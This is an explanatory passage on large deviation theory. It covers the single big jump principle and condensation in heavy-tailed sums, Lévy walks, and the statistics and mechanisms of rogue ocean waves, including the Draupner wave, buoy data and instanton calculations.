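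The distinction also matters for the diffusing particles from the start of this section. Suppose independent particles start at uniform density to the left of some point, with none to the right. In Derrida's quenched case, the initial density is fixed exactly, for instance by spacing the particles evenly. In the annealed case, the initial positions are random with the same average density. Both cases have the same D, the same σ and the same expected number of particles crossing to the right by a given time, but the variance of that number is only 71% as large in the quenched case.

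If 100 particles are expected to cross, the leading-order estimate of the probability that at least 200 do is about exp(−39) in the annealed case and exp(−60) in the quenched case. The event is more likely in the annealed case because the starting positions are random, so particles may already be crowded near the boundary, where they are most likely to cross. When twice the expected number cross, the most likely initial density next to the boundary is 50% above normal.

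### What a coarse description has to keep

A coarse description can predict the probability of a rare event only if it keeps the quantities that determine how unlikely the event is. For the current through a line of hopping particles, these are the diffusivity and the mobility, together with the initial fluctuations if the system has not reached a steady state. For extinction, they include the sizes of the jumps as well as the drift and variance. For a slow variable driven by fast ones, they are the full generating function of the fast variables' push, unless that push is Gaussian.

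We can test whether a description is enough to predict a rare event's rate by looking for two systems that share the description but have different rates. The three models with the same diffusion equation show that D alone is not enough, and the two walks with drift 4 and variance 6 show that a mean and a variance are not enough. When such systems exist, measuring the same averages more accurately will not help. To tell the hopping models apart, someone who had measured only the average profile and current would also need to measure fluctuations or the response to a force.

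A description that is sufficient for one event may also be useless for another. In the exclusion process at equilibrium with a density of 1/2, all arrangements of particles are equally likely, and D and σ correctly give the rates of unusual densities and currents. They do not give the probability that the sites alternate perfectly between occupied and empty. Every long stretch of this pattern has the usual density of 1/2, so the coarse rate function is zero. But only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of 100 sites have this pattern, so its probability is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.

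## Many small deviations or one large jump

When 100 throws of a fair die average 4.5, the excess is spread across the throws, because the probabilities of all six faces shift. Other random quantities reach a rare total through one enormous term and many ordinary ones. An insurer, for example, can have a terrible year because most claims were somewhat larger than usual or because of one hurricane. The mean and variance of the claims do not determine which is more likely.

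### Two terms with a large sum

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent and non-negative, with the same density f, and we learn that their sum is a large number d. Given this sum, the probability density of X₁ at y is proportional to f(y)f(d − y). The negative logarithm of this product measures, up to an additive constant, how unlikely the split into y and d − y is.

| f(x) proportional to | Cost of an even split | Cost if one term supplies everything | Usual outcome for large d |
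|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x²/2) | d²/4 | d²/2 | Nearly equal terms |
| exp(−x) | d | d | All splits equally likely |
| exp(−√x) | 1.41√d | √d | One term supplies nearly everything |

When two terms with density exp(−√x)/2 sum to 1,000, the larger one makes up more than 90% of the sum in about 99.6% of cases. With the exponential density, this happens in 20% of cases, however large the sum is.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the average of exp(sX) is infinite for every positive s, and light-tailed otherwise. Of the three densities in the table, only exp(−√x) is heavy-tailed. A non-negative distribution is subexponential if the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X₁ > x) tends to 2 as x grows. The limit is 2 because either term can exceed x on its own, and other ways for the sum to exceed x become negligible. Power laws, lognormal distributions and stretched exponentials, which decay like exp(−x^α) with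 α between 0 and 1, are all subexponential. Every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed.

Light-tailed distributions can also produce a dominant term. Lehtomaa (2018), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, compares two light-tailed densities, proportional to exp(−x − √x) and exp(−x + √x). Given that the sum of two terms is a large number d, the first density produces one dominant term, while the second produces nearly equal terms, even though its tail is thicker. The factor exp(−x) contributes exp(−d) to every split of d, so only the square root affects which split is likely. In general, subject to a technical condition, a density f produces one dominant term if the graph of ln f eventually curves upwards, and nearly equal terms if it eventually curves downwards.

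Xu, Scheutzow and Wang (2014), in *On a transformation between distributions*, found more light-tailed examples by transforming heavy-tailed distributions. These light-tailed distributions need not be subexponential. For a density proportional to exp(−x − √x), the ratio in the definition of subexponential tends to about 8.8 instead of 2, because each unit the ordinary term contributes reduces the required jump by one unit, which makes that jump about e times as likely.

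### The single big jump principle

For n independent terms with the same subexponential distribution, the single big jump principle is

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ nP(X₁ > x) for large x.

*Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* explains that the factor n appears because any of the n terms can make the jump. The right-hand side is also approximately the chance that the largest term exceeds x, so the sum and its largest term have the same tail. Some versions of the principle allow dependence, such as the one in *The principle of a single big jump* for random walks whose steps are independent only once we know the state of a background process.

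If n is fixed, the approximation becomes accurate once x is large enough. If n also grows, x has to grow fast enough to stay out of reach of ordinary fluctuations. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, describe a result by Nagaev that covers both regimes. It applies to terms with mean zero, variance σ² and a right tail that decays like x^(−β) with β above 2, provided that the average of |X|^(2+δ) is finite for some positive δ. For x of at least √n,

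P(sum ≥ x) ≈ (Gaussian tail beyond x/(σ√n) standard deviations) + nP(X > x).

For example, suppose the terms are symmetric and P(|X| > x) = x⁻⁴ for x above 1, which gives a variance of 2. For 10,000 terms, the Gaussian part is about 650 times the jump part at four standard deviations. The two are equal near 5.6 standard deviations, and at eight standard deviations the jump part is about five million times the Gaussian part. If β is below 2, the variance is infinite and every large deviation comes from one big jump.

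Cramér's theorem fails for all heavy-tailed terms because, as with power laws, λ(k) is infinite for every positive k. Let μ be the mean of one term and a some value above it. One term of size about n(a − μ), with the others behaving as usual, is enough to bring the average of n terms up to a. The probability that the average reaches a is therefore at least about nP(X > n(a − μ)). For power laws and stretched exponentials, the logarithm of this bound, divided by n, goes to zero, so the probability decays more slowly than exponentially in n. The rate function at speed n is then zero everywhere above the mean, as Filiasi, Livan and colleagues (2012) explain in *On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions*.

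Such averages are still rare even though their rate at speed n is zero, as in the flat stretch of the Ising model. If the density is proportional to exp(−√|x|), the probability that the average of n terms exceeds 100 is roughly exp(−√(100n)). Increasing n from 100 to 400 doubles the exponent from −100 to −200, whereas it would quadruple under Cramér's theorem. Cramér's theorem still holds for unusually low averages of non-negative terms, since no single term can lower the total by much.

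### The changeover for 100 terms

Take 100 independent terms with density ¼exp(−√|x|), which have mean 0 and variance 120. Their sum has a variance of 12,000, so its standard deviation is about 110. Suppose the sum reaches a large value x. Ignoring prefactors,

- spreading x over all the terms costs x²/24,000, as in the bell curve;
- a jump of size y by one term costs √y;
- a jump of size y, with the remaining x − y spread over the other terms, costs √y + (x − y)²/24,000.

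We choose y to minimize the last expression. Setting its derivative to zero gives x = y + 6,000/√y, which has no solution when x is below about 624. For such x, the minimum is at y = 0, where the whole excess is spread out and there is no jump. For larger x, the equation has two solutions. The larger one gives a local minimum, and we compare the expression's value there with its value at y = 0.

| Sum x | Standard deviations | Cost without a jump | Best jump y | Cost with that jump | Jump's share of x |
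|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 6.4 | 20.4 | 400 | 23.8 | 57% |
| 786 | 7.2 | 25.8 | 524 | 25.8 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 41.7 | 786 | 29.9 | 79% |
| 1,500 | 13.7 | 93.8 | 1,336 | 37.7 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 18.3 | 166.7 | 1,861 | 43.9 | 93% |

At a sum of 700, the excess is still more likely to come from many small deviations than from one large jump. The two are about equally likely near 786. As the sum passes that point, the most likely jump size changes abruptly from 0 to about 524, two thirds of the sum. At 1,500, a calculation using only the mean and variance would underestimate the sum's probability by a factor of about 10²⁴.

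*Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums* (Smith, 2025) gives general formulas for the changeover. For this density, the jump's share at the changeover is two thirds for any n, while the changeover's position grows like n^(2/3). Ordinary fluctuations grow only like √n, so with more terms the changeover lies more standard deviations from the mean.

### Why physicists call this condensation

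The name comes from models of particles distributed over many sites. In the version Filiasi and colleagues describe, particles interact only if they are on the same site, and a site's energy grows more slowly than the number of particles on it. The total number of particles is fixed, just as we fixed the sum. If the average density is above a critical value, all the excess particles gather on one site, much as excess vapour collects in a droplet, and the other sites stay at the critical density. The excess could have gathered on any site, so the outcome breaks the symmetry between them.

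The same kind of transition can occur when successive terms depend on each other. *Dynamical phase transition for a logarithm observable in chaotic systems* (2026) reports one in which the excess comes from a localised stretch of the motion instead of a single term. In a motion of N steps, the length of this stretch is of order N^(1/3), so the fraction of the motion it occupies approaches zero as N grows.

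### Corrections for a finite number of terms

At a sum of 786, many small deviations and one large jump have the same leading-order exponent, but their probabilities differ. Any of the 100 terms can make the jump, and jumps of quite different sizes have nearly the same exponent. Including these factors makes the single-jump contribution nearly 8,000 times the Gaussian one. For 100 terms, big jumps therefore become important well below 7.2 standard deviations.

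Smith shows that this kind of error is common. Near the changeover, the leading-order theory can be wrong by several orders of magnitude even for 10,000 terms, and in his examples it severely underestimates how likely the events are. His correction has three main parts:

1. It replaces the Gaussian exponent for the ordinary terms with a series that includes higher cumulants, which describe features such as how heavy the tails are.
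2. It includes the prefactors, among them the number of terms that could make the jump.
3. Near the changeover, it adds the contributions with and without a jump instead of keeping only the larger one.

With 201 terms and the same density, the corrected formula agrees closely with a numerical calculation of the exact distribution. For symmetric terms with tail exp(−|x|^α), the correction to the Gaussian exponent near the changeover shrinks to zero as n grows if α is below 2/3. If α is above 2/3, the correction grows with n, so the plain Gaussian exponent never becomes accurate there.

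The simplest approximation in *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics* (Burov, 2026) keeps the exact distribution of one term, replaces the sum of the others with a Gaussian, and subtracts what this counts more than once. Burov tested it on the same density with 10, 50, 100 and 500 terms. It works well in the centre and far tail, but its largest errors are near the changeover. Keeping the exact distribution of two terms reduces the errors, which indicates that some sums in this range contain more than one unusually large term.

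The formula nP(X > x) is accurate only for even larger sums. For 100 terms with this density, an approximation that Burov takes from Bassanoni and Hamdi multiplies the corresponding density by (1 + 15/x)⁹⁹. This factor is about 2.7 at a sum of 1,500 and still 1.16 at 10,000. So a single term can dominate the sum while ordinary fluctuations in the others still noticeably reduce how large that term must be.

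### When one jump is not enough

Many real quantities have an upper limit. An insurance policy may cap the payment on each claim, for example, so one claim can't account for an arbitrarily large total. In *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs*, Kerriou and Mörters (2022) study n independent terms with a power-law tail and a maximum size of n. If the sum exceeds its mean by ρn, with ρ between the whole numbers k − 1 and k, then almost always exactly k terms are large. An excess of 2.5n, for instance, takes three large terms, which share the excess while the others behave as usual.

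Each additional jump makes the event much less likely. If the tail before truncation is P(X > x) = x⁻² and n is 1,000, the expected number of terms at the limit is 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.001. An excess that needs three jumps is therefore about a thousand times less likely than one that needs two, apart from constant factors.

Several jumps can also be necessary when the terms are vectors and every component of the sum has to be large. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026) proves a "few-big-jumps" principle for such sums.

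### A walker with a speed limit

A Lévy walk is a simple model of motion with occasional very long flights. The walker moves along a line at a constant speed v. Each flight has a random direction and a length drawn from a power law. Physicists use Lévy walks to model, among other things, the spread of heat in some one-dimensional systems, where the speed of sound limits how fast the heat can spread.

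By time T, the walker cannot be farther than vT from its starting point, so the power law cannot continue forever. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, adapt the principle by counting only the flights that start early enough:

P(distance > r) ≈ (T − r/v)/⟨τ⟩ × P(flight > r),

where ⟨τ⟩ is the average duration of a flight. A flight needs a time r/v to cover the distance r, so it has to start before T − r/v. The fraction is the expected number of flights that do.

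For example, suppose the speed is 1 and the chance that a flight is longer than r is r^(−3/2) for r above 1. The average flight then lasts three units of time. By time 10,000, the chance that the walker is more than 5,000 from the start is about 0.47%. Counting all the flights would give 0.94%, because it would include flights that start too late to cover 5,000 by time 10,000. The formula also correctly gives zero beyond a distance of 10,000. It holds for distances comparable to this maximum, but closer to the start many flights contribute.

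A single exponent can determine whether a randomly moving particle reaches an extreme distance through one large jump. Hamdi, Burov and Barkai (2024), in *Laplace's first law of errors applied to diffusive motion*, model a particle that waits a random time before each instantaneous jump, with jump lengths distributed like exp(−c|x|^β). For β above 1, the usual large deviation calculation works and gives nearly exponential tails for the particle's position. For β below 1, the generating function diverges and one big jump determines the tail.

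### Measuring the share of the largest term

We can find out how a system produces rare totals by collecting many of them and measuring the largest term's share of the excess in each. If many small deviations together produce the excess, this share falls towards zero as the number of terms grows. If a single big jump produces it, the share stays well above zero and approaches one far beyond the changeover.

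The distribution of these shares is more informative than their average. Near the changeover, half the cases might have a term that supplies two thirds of the excess, while the other half have no dominant term. The average share would then be about a third, which is typical of neither group.

Selecting cases by their total also matters. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, considers pairs of terms and conditions on the smaller one exceeding a high threshold. With a stretched-exponential tail, the two terms are then nearly equal, because neither is likely to go far beyond the threshold. If we instead select pairs with a large sum, one term usually makes up almost all of the total.

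The answer can also depend on how we divide the total into terms. Kerriou and Mörters apply their theorem to a random network in which each point sends links to all points within a random distance, and these distances have a power-law tail. When the network has far more links than usual, a few points send a large share of them, but no point receives a large share. The excess therefore appears as a few large jumps if we count links by sender, but as many small deviations if we count them by receiver.

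A large sum of heavy-tailed terms may not come from one big jump if the terms depend on each other. Filiasi and colleagues found that large movements in stock prices more often came from gradual drifts than from single jumps. They had expected mainly single jumps because changes in stock prices have heavy tails. They attribute the drifts to correlations between successive price changes, which spread a large movement over many steps.

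### What ordinary data cannot show

It is hard to determine which pattern produces rare totals without collecting some of them. We can fit a distribution to ordinary observations of single terms and calculate which pattern it implies, but the calculation depends on terms that ordinary data almost never contain. In the example with 100 terms, the jump at the leading-order changeover is 524, and only about one term in 730 million is larger.

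To illustrate the problem, Smith imagines cutting off the tail of a heavy-tailed distribution at some high value and rescaling the rest. The new distribution hardly differs from the old one for ordinary values, but Cramér's theorem now applies because the terms have a maximum size.

Suppose we cut off the density ¼exp(−√|x|) at 400 in both directions. Only about one observation in 23 million from the original distribution lies beyond these limits, so a sample of a million has about a 96% chance of containing none. No statistical test could reliably tell the two distributions apart from such a sample. Yet they differ greatly in how likely 100 terms are to total 1,500. Under the original distribution, the total most likely comes from one large jump, and its probability is e^−37.7 to leading order. With the cut-off, it most likely comes from two jumps of 400, with the remaining 700 spread over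 the other terms, and the probability falls to e^−60.4, which is several billion times smaller.

More data would help only if they included terms of the size that matters, or if we had an independent reason, such as a physical limit, to trust a particular tail. A good fit to the data is not enough. Klar examines a classic set of 40 losses from wind disasters, for which earlier goodness-of-fit tests had found no evidence against a power law. If P(X > x) decays like x^(−α), the estimate of α should be roughly the same whatever threshold we set for including losses. Klar's estimate is 0.79 for all 40 losses, 1.26 for the 15 largest and 2.89 for the 10 largest. If α were 0.79, the mean loss would be infinite, while if it were 2.89, both the mean and the variance would be finite.

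## Rogue ocean waves and the limits of the Gaussian sea

Klar had only 40 wind losses from which to estimate a tail, while oceanographers have measured billions of waves and know the equations that describe how water moves. Yet the simplest statistical model of the sea predicts that the highest crests are hundreds of times rarer than they are, and researchers still disagree about what produces them.

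### Heights and crests in a Gaussian sea

The linear model treats the sea surface as the sum of many small waves with random phases, which pass through each other without interacting. By the central limit theorem, the elevation of the water at a fixed point has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The significant wave height Hs is defined as 4σ, which is close to the average height of the highest third of the waves. A wave's height H is measured from trough to crest, and its crest height c from the still water level. By the usual criteria, a wave is rogue if H exceeds 2Hs or c exceeds 1.25Hs.

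The model gives the probability of both events in three steps.

1. If most of the energy lies in a narrow band of frequencies, the elevation looks like a regular wave whose amplitude A changes slowly. It can be written as X cos ωt + Y sin ωt, where X and Y are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ, and A² = X² + Y².
2. The chance that the point (X, Y) lies farther than a from the origin is exp(−a²/(2σ²)). This is the Rayleigh distribution.
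3. The crest height is A. The trough is as deep as the crest is high, so the wave height is 2A. Substituting σ = Hs/4 gives

P(height > H) = exp(−2(H/Hs)²),

P(crest > c) = exp(−8(c/Hs)²).

About one wave in 3,000 is therefore higher than 2Hs. If a wave passes every ten seconds, that is one every eight hours. About one wave in 270,000 has a crest above 1.25Hs.

### The Draupner wave

On 1 January 1995, a downward-pointing laser on the Draupner E platform, midway between Norway and Scotland, recorded the most famous rogue wave. Haver's *A Possible Freak Wave Event Measured at the Draupner Jacket* describes the measurement from the perspective of Statoil, the Norwegian oil company. The significant wave height was 11.9 m, and the rogue wave was close to 26 m high, with a crest about 18.5 m above still water. *The directional spreading of the Draupner wave and sea-state*, by Adcock and Taylor,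 gives the wave's height as 25.6 m.

The Draupner wave's height was 2.15Hs and its crest was 1.55Hs. Under the Rayleigh law, the probability that a given wave is at least this high is about one in 10,000, and the probability of a crest at least this high is about one in 250 million. According to *On Oceanic Rogue Waves* (2015), the sea state lasted five hours and had a mean period of 13.1 seconds, so about 1,400 waves passed. The law therefore gives about a 12% chance that at least one of them would reach the Draupner wave's height, but only about a one in 180,000 chance that one would reach its crest height. The storm would have had to last about a century to produce one such crest on average.

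People remember the Draupner wave because it was extreme, so we should allow for all the storms in which instruments recorded no such wave. But even in 1,000 storms like the Draupner storm, a Gaussian sea would have only about a 0.5% chance of producing such a crest. Haver argues that the wave would still be unusual after correcting for any plausible measurement error.

The two probabilities differ so much because the wave was lopsided. Its crest was 18.5 m high and its trough only about 7 m deep, whereas the derivation above makes them equal. Engineers had designed for waves of this size, but they did not expect such a high crest while Hs was only 12 m. They had estimated a 1% chance per year of a wave about 27 m high, and a 0.01% chance of a 19.5 m crest.

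### Sharper crests and flatter troughs

Real water waves have sharper crests and flatter troughs than sine waves. To a second approximation, a wave of amplitude a carries a smaller wave of half its length, called a bound wave because it cannot travel separately. In deep water, the bound wave raises both the crest and the trough by ½ka², where k is 2π divided by the main wave's length. The height from trough to crest is still 2a, so this correction affects the law for crests but not the one for heights.

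The corrected law for crests is named after Aziz Tayfun. Let μ = kσ be the steepness of the sea. The probability that a crest exceeds c is exp(−8s²), where s is the solution of

c/Hs = s + 2μs².

For the Draupner sea, with a wavelength of 250 m, μ is about 0.075. A crest of 18.5 m then requires a linear amplitude of 15.5 m, because the bound wave adds the other 3 m. The table shows how many waves pass, on average, for each crest above a given height, in this sea and in a gentler one.

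| Crest height ÷ Hs | Gaussian sea | Tayfun law, μ = 0.05 | Tayfun law, μ = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3,000 | 820 | 510 |
| 1.25 | 270,000 | 24,000 | 11,000 |
| 1.50 | 66 million | 1.2 million | 340,000 |
| 1.55 (Draupner) | 250 million | 3.1 million | 760,000 |

With the steeper value, the storm would need to last about four months instead of a century to produce such a crest. The chance of seeing one within five hours is about 1 in 550, which is not surprising given how many storms platforms have recorded.

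Fedele, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *Real world ocean rogue waves explained without the modulational instability*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating the seas that produced three well-known rogue waves, including Draupner. In the simulations, a crest exceeded 1.25Hs about once in 20,000 waves, and 1.5Hs about once in 500,000. They compared the first rate with two sets of measurements. A survey of 122 million waves, most recorded at North Sea platforms, contained 3,649 rogue waves, or one in 33,000. Off the west coast of Ireland, 13 of 750,873 waves were rogue, or one in 58,000. Both measured rates are much closer to the second-order result than to the Gaussian one.

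The Draupner record is also odd because the average water level under the crest was higher than usual, whereas second-order theory predicts a slight drop under a large group of waves travelling in one direction. Two wave systems crossing at nearly a right angle could explain the rise. Fedele and colleagues obtained a rise by simulating two identical systems at 90 degrees, and *Extreme waves in crossing sea states* (2018) reports one in simulations using the Draupner spectrum. Whether the seas crossed that day is less certain. Fedele's reconstruction of the weather does not show crossing seas, but a more detailed one by the European weather centre ECMWF shows waves from a polar low running into a local wind sea. Even in crossing seas, the extreme waves in the 2018 simulations came mainly from waves that happened to coincide, with bound waves sharpening the crests.

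### Waves that take energy from their neighbours

Haver favoured a different explanation, modulational (or Benjamin–Feir) instability, in which one wave grows by taking energy from the waves around it.

In deep water, a steep wave travels slightly faster than a low one of the same length. If the waves in one stretch of a long, regular train are a little higher, their crests move forward faster, so the waves ahead of them bunch up and those behind spread out. The energy of short waves travels more slowly than that of long waves, so the energy at the front falls back, the energy at the rear catches up, and both add to the high stretch in the middle.

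Dispersion, the tendency of waves of different lengths to separate, works against this. The nonlinear Schrödinger equation is the simplest equation that contains both effects. It describes how the envelope ψ evolves, where the absolute value of ψ is the local wave amplitude. A term proportional to the second derivative of ψ spreads a wave group out, and a term proportional to |ψ|²ψ concentrates it. The Benjamin–Feir index compares the two effects by dividing the steepness of the sea by the width of its spectrum. A steep sea with a narrow spectrum has a high index and is prone to the instability.

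The instability certainly occurs in long tanks. *Extreme waves and modulational instability* describes early flume experiments in which the statistics of irregular waves showed signs of it. But every wave in a flume travels in the same direction, with a crest that stretches from wall to wall, and the paper gives this as a reason not to apply the results directly to the sea. In an ordinary wind sea, waves travel in many directions, so energy can escape sideways before a wave group has time to concentrate.

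In the simulations by Fedele and colleagues, this makes the instability negligible. They measured its effect by the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive when the tails are heavier. The instability contributed about 0.001 to the excess kurtosis, while bound waves contributed about 0.01. They also argue that many earlier simulations exaggerated the instability by starting from a Gaussian sea with the same statistics everywhere, which produces a temporary burst of large waves. *Rogue events in spatio-temporal numerical simulations of unidirectional waves* (2016) likewise describes the effect as mostly transient and much weaker once the sea has settled.

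### What billions of measured waves show

In the largest statistical test, *Real-world rogue wave probabilities*, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2021) analysed about 1.5 billion waves recorded by buoys at 158 sites around the coasts of the United States and its territories. About 100,000 waves, or one in 15,000, exceeded 2Hs in height. The Rayleigh law predicts five times as many, but it predicts far too few rogue waves when they are defined by crest height.

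This is because real spectra are not very narrow, so a high crest often has a shallower trough next to it. If r is the correlation between the two, the exponent in the law for heights becomes −4(H/Hs)²/(1 + r) to leading order, which matches the Rayleigh law when r is 1. For a height of 2Hs, lowering r from 1 to 0.6 changes the exponent from −8 to −10, which makes the wave about seven times less likely.

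Of 12 sea properties, this correlation best predicted rogue heights in the buoy data. The probability of a wave above 2Hs rose from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ as the correlation increased. The Benjamin–Feir index predicted little, although it had a small positive effect in seas dominated by short waves, such as those in storms. Kurtosis appeared predictive only because a rogue wave raises the kurtosis of the record that contains it. When the measurement ended three waves earlier, kurtosis lost almost all its predictive power.

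Knobler, Malila and colleagues (2025) also question the importance of the instability in *Effects of bound-wave asymmetry on North Sea rogue waves*. They used nearly 27,500 half-hour laser records from the Ekofisk platform between 2003 and 2020, as Fedele explains in Live Science's *'Rogue waves' can be 65 feet tall, but they aren't 'freak occurrences'*. Fedele co-wrote both this study and the 2016 one, and his university, Georgia Tech, calls him a longtime sceptic of the usual explanations. But Häfner's group reached much the same view using different instruments in different waters.

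The same explanation fits a wave even more extreme than Draupner. Gemmrich and Cicon (2022), in *Generation mechanism and prediction of an observed extreme rogue wave*, report a 17.6 m wave that a buoy off western Canada recorded when Hs was only 6.05 m. Its crest height was nearly 2Hs, which under the Gaussian law would occur about once in 40 trillion waves. They found that modulational instability did not contribute significantly.

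Some field evidence suggests that nonlinear focusing does matter, at least for the largest rogue waves. *Nonlinear Fourier classification of 663 rogue waves measured in the Philippine Sea* breaks each buoy record into components of the nonlinear Schrödinger equation instead of sine waves. In 75.1% of the rogue records, the dominant component was of a stable kind, as expected under the linear account. But among rogue waves higher than 15 m, 90.9% belonged to the types associated with nonlinear focusing. An average over all rogue waves could therefore hide a mechanism that matters mainly for the largest, which are the ones that sink ships. However, every comparison record of a non-rogue wave above 14 m was also of a nonlinear type, so the nonlinear components may accompany high, steep seas in general, with or without a rogue wave.

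*The Making of the Andrea Wave and other Rogues* examines a day of wave records from Ekofisk in 2007. Crests up to 1.08Hs followed a third-order version of the Tayfun law, and higher crests were more frequent than the law predicts. Only two crests that day reached 1.25Hs, so the evidence for an excess of rogue crests comes from very few waves.

The large data sets also have uneven coverage. Häfner and colleagues warn that their buoys are mostly near coasts, in moderate seas, and may underestimate extreme crests. Azevedo, Marcon and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue wave indicators from global models and buoy data*, still call the formation of rogue waves poorly understood. They use an archive of more than 4 billion waves from the same buoy network, and find that the crest–trough correlation at any one moment is a poor warning sign because ordinary seas often reach the same values. In a closer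 study of 81 rogue events at four stations, the correlation usually fell below 0.5 and then rose quickly above 0.6 before the wave arrived. How useful this pattern is as a warning depends on how often it occurs without a rogue wave following.

On balance, the measurements suggest that chance alignment and bound waves cause most rogue waves. They do not rule out modulational instability as a cause in the rare seas that are steep, narrow in spectrum and nearly unidirectional. Haver (2005) suggested using the term "freak wave" only for events that the second-order model cannot explain, which would exclude most of the rogue waves in these data sets.

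### The least unlikely sea that produces a rogue wave

With large deviation theory, researchers don't have to choose between the mechanisms in advance. In *Rogue Waves and Large Deviations in Deep Sea*, Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) looked for the most likely initial sea that would develop a rogue wave. Their instanton differs from that of a noisy particle because all the randomness is in the starting state. Their method has four steps.

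1. Describe the initial sea as a sum of sine waves with random Gaussian coefficients aₙ. A spectrum based on North Sea observations fixes the variances Cₙ.
2. The probability density of an initial sea is proportional to exp(−½Σ|aₙ|²/Cₙ), so its cost is ½Σ|aₙ|²/Cₙ.
3. Let each initial sea develop for a time T according to a more accurate version of the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, with no further randomness.
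4. Among all initial seas in which the amplitude reaches at least z somewhere at time T, find the one with the lowest cost, I(z). The probability of reaching z is then about exp(−I(z)).

The large parameter here is the required amplitude z. To find the minimum, the researchers subtracted λ times the final amplitude from the cost function, minimised the difference for many values of λ, and recorded the z that each λ produced.

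In the linear case, we can do the minimisation by hand. Let aₙ now be the contribution of component n to the elevation at the chosen point, so that the variances Cₙ add up to σ². The most likely way for the contributions to add up to z is aₙ = zCₙ/σ². The minimum is then z²/(2σ²), or 8(z/Hs)², which is the exponent of the Rayleigh law for crests. The components all peak together, and each contributes in proportion to its variance, which gives the wave the shape of the sea's autocorrelation function. So a linear rogue wave comes from many small deviations. A crest of 18.5 m in the Draupner sea is 6.2 standard deviations above still water, but with 100 equal components, each would need to be only 0.62 of its own standard deviation above zero.

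For the nonlinear equation, Dematteis and colleagues had to find the minimum numerically. They studied a rough sea with Hs of 3.3 m and a high sea with Hs of 8.2 m, and checked the results against a million random simulations of each. The two methods agreed over about five orders of magnitude in probability. In the rough sea, the chance of an amplitude of 6 m somewhere in the simulated stretch rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ at the start to 10⁻⁵ after 20 minutes. The initial Gaussian distribution therefore greatly underestimates the later probability of extreme waves, which can be calculated from the spectrum and the equation of motion.

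The calculation also predicts that the optimal initial sea for a rogue wave contains waves of ordinary height in a very specific pattern. When the researchers averaged all the random simulations of the rough sea in which the amplitude reached 4.8 m after 20 minutes, the average closely followed the optimal solution throughout. Individual runs varied around it, but only slightly near the final peak.

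The formula for repeated tries gives probabilities over longer periods. In the rough sea, rogue waves are roughly independent if they are more than ten minutes apart, and the chance of an amplitude of at least 4 m at any one moment is 0.011. Eleven hours contain 66 ten-minute intervals, so the chance of at least one such wave is 1 − 0.989⁶⁶, or about 50%. A longer stretch of sea needs a similar correction, because a rogue wave could appear in any part of it, and the single most likely state that produces a rogue wave does not account for all these places.

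The agreement with random simulations shows that the large deviation estimate is accurate for this equation, but not that the equation describes real water.

### Rogue waves in a 270-metre tank

In *Experimental Evidence of Hydrodynamic Instantons* (2019), Dematteis, Grafke and colleagues made that comparison with measurements from a tank in Norway. A wave maker at one end produced random waves about 3.5 m long with a realistic spectrum, and 19 probes along the centre recorded the water level 40 times a second. Each of the three sets of runs consisted of five 25-minute records. The researchers selected the highest crests at a probe 45 m from the wave maker and traced them back to earlier probes.

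| Runs | Hs | Nonlinear ÷ dispersive effects | Minimum crest | Crests selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | 0.11 m | 0.15 | 1.0Hs | 78 |
| Intermediate | 0.13 m | 1.13 | 1.1Hs | 99 |
| Highly nonlinear | 0.15 m | 2.23 | 1.2Hs | 88 |

For each set, they used the ordinary nonlinear Schrödinger equation to compute the most likely initial sea that leads to an extreme wave, then compared its later development with the average of the selected waves. The two matched closely in all three sets, from the early probes to the peak. Individual waves varied little around the average near the peak, as expected if rare events happen in nearly the same way.

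The result includes two older theories as limits. In the nearly linear runs, the instanton is almost identical to the autocorrelation shape derived above, and the wave forms and disappears within about 9 m of the tank. In the highly nonlinear runs, the instanton's peak looks like a Peregrine soliton, an exact solution of the nonlinear Schrödinger equation in which a small bump on a regular wave train grows to three times the surrounding amplitude and then vanishes. These waves persist for about 65 m. Farther from the peak, the measured waves differ from the soliton but still follow the instanton. Intermediate waves have features of both limits.

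The number of selected waves is puzzlingly high. At one wave every 1.5 seconds, the nearly linear runs contain about 5,000 waves. The Rayleigh law predicts that about two of them have crests above Hs, and the Tayfun law predicts about six, but the paper reports 78. If the effective threshold was lower than stated, the experiment tested the shape of less extreme waves than the table suggests.

Wave probabilities are harder to test in the tank than wave shapes, because steep waves break and the equation does not include breaking, which removes some of the highest crests. For the intermediate runs, Dematteis and colleagues found reasonable agreement between the predicted and measured tails, but could not say how accurate the prediction was.

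### From one direction to many

The instanton reproduces chance alignment in one set of experimental runs and nonlinear focusing in another, so its success in both does not settle which is more common at sea. That depends on the spectrum, including how widely the waves spread in direction, and the waves in the flume all travel in one direction. If Fedele and colleagues are right, the instanton for a typical storm would be close to the linear one, with sharper crests. If the instability matters in some storms, the instanton for those storms should look more like the Peregrine soliton.

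Dematteis and colleagues see no obstacle to repeating the calculation with two horizontal dimensions. One practical difficulty is that measurements of the directional spectrum are uncertain, especially near its peak, where errors would probably affect the result most. Currents and an uneven sea floor can also concentrate waves, and would have to be added to the equation.

A test at sea would also need measurements from more than one point, because a record from a single point shows how a wave rises and falls but not how far its crest extends sideways. In *On the shape and likelihood of oceanic rogue waves*, Benetazzo, Ardhuin and colleagues (2017) used stereo cameras to reconstruct patches of the sea surface over time, and isolated the highest wave in each record. With enough of these recordings, researchers could average the rogue waves and compare the average with a two-dimensional instanton,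 as they did in the tank.

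## How to compute probabilities too small to sample directly

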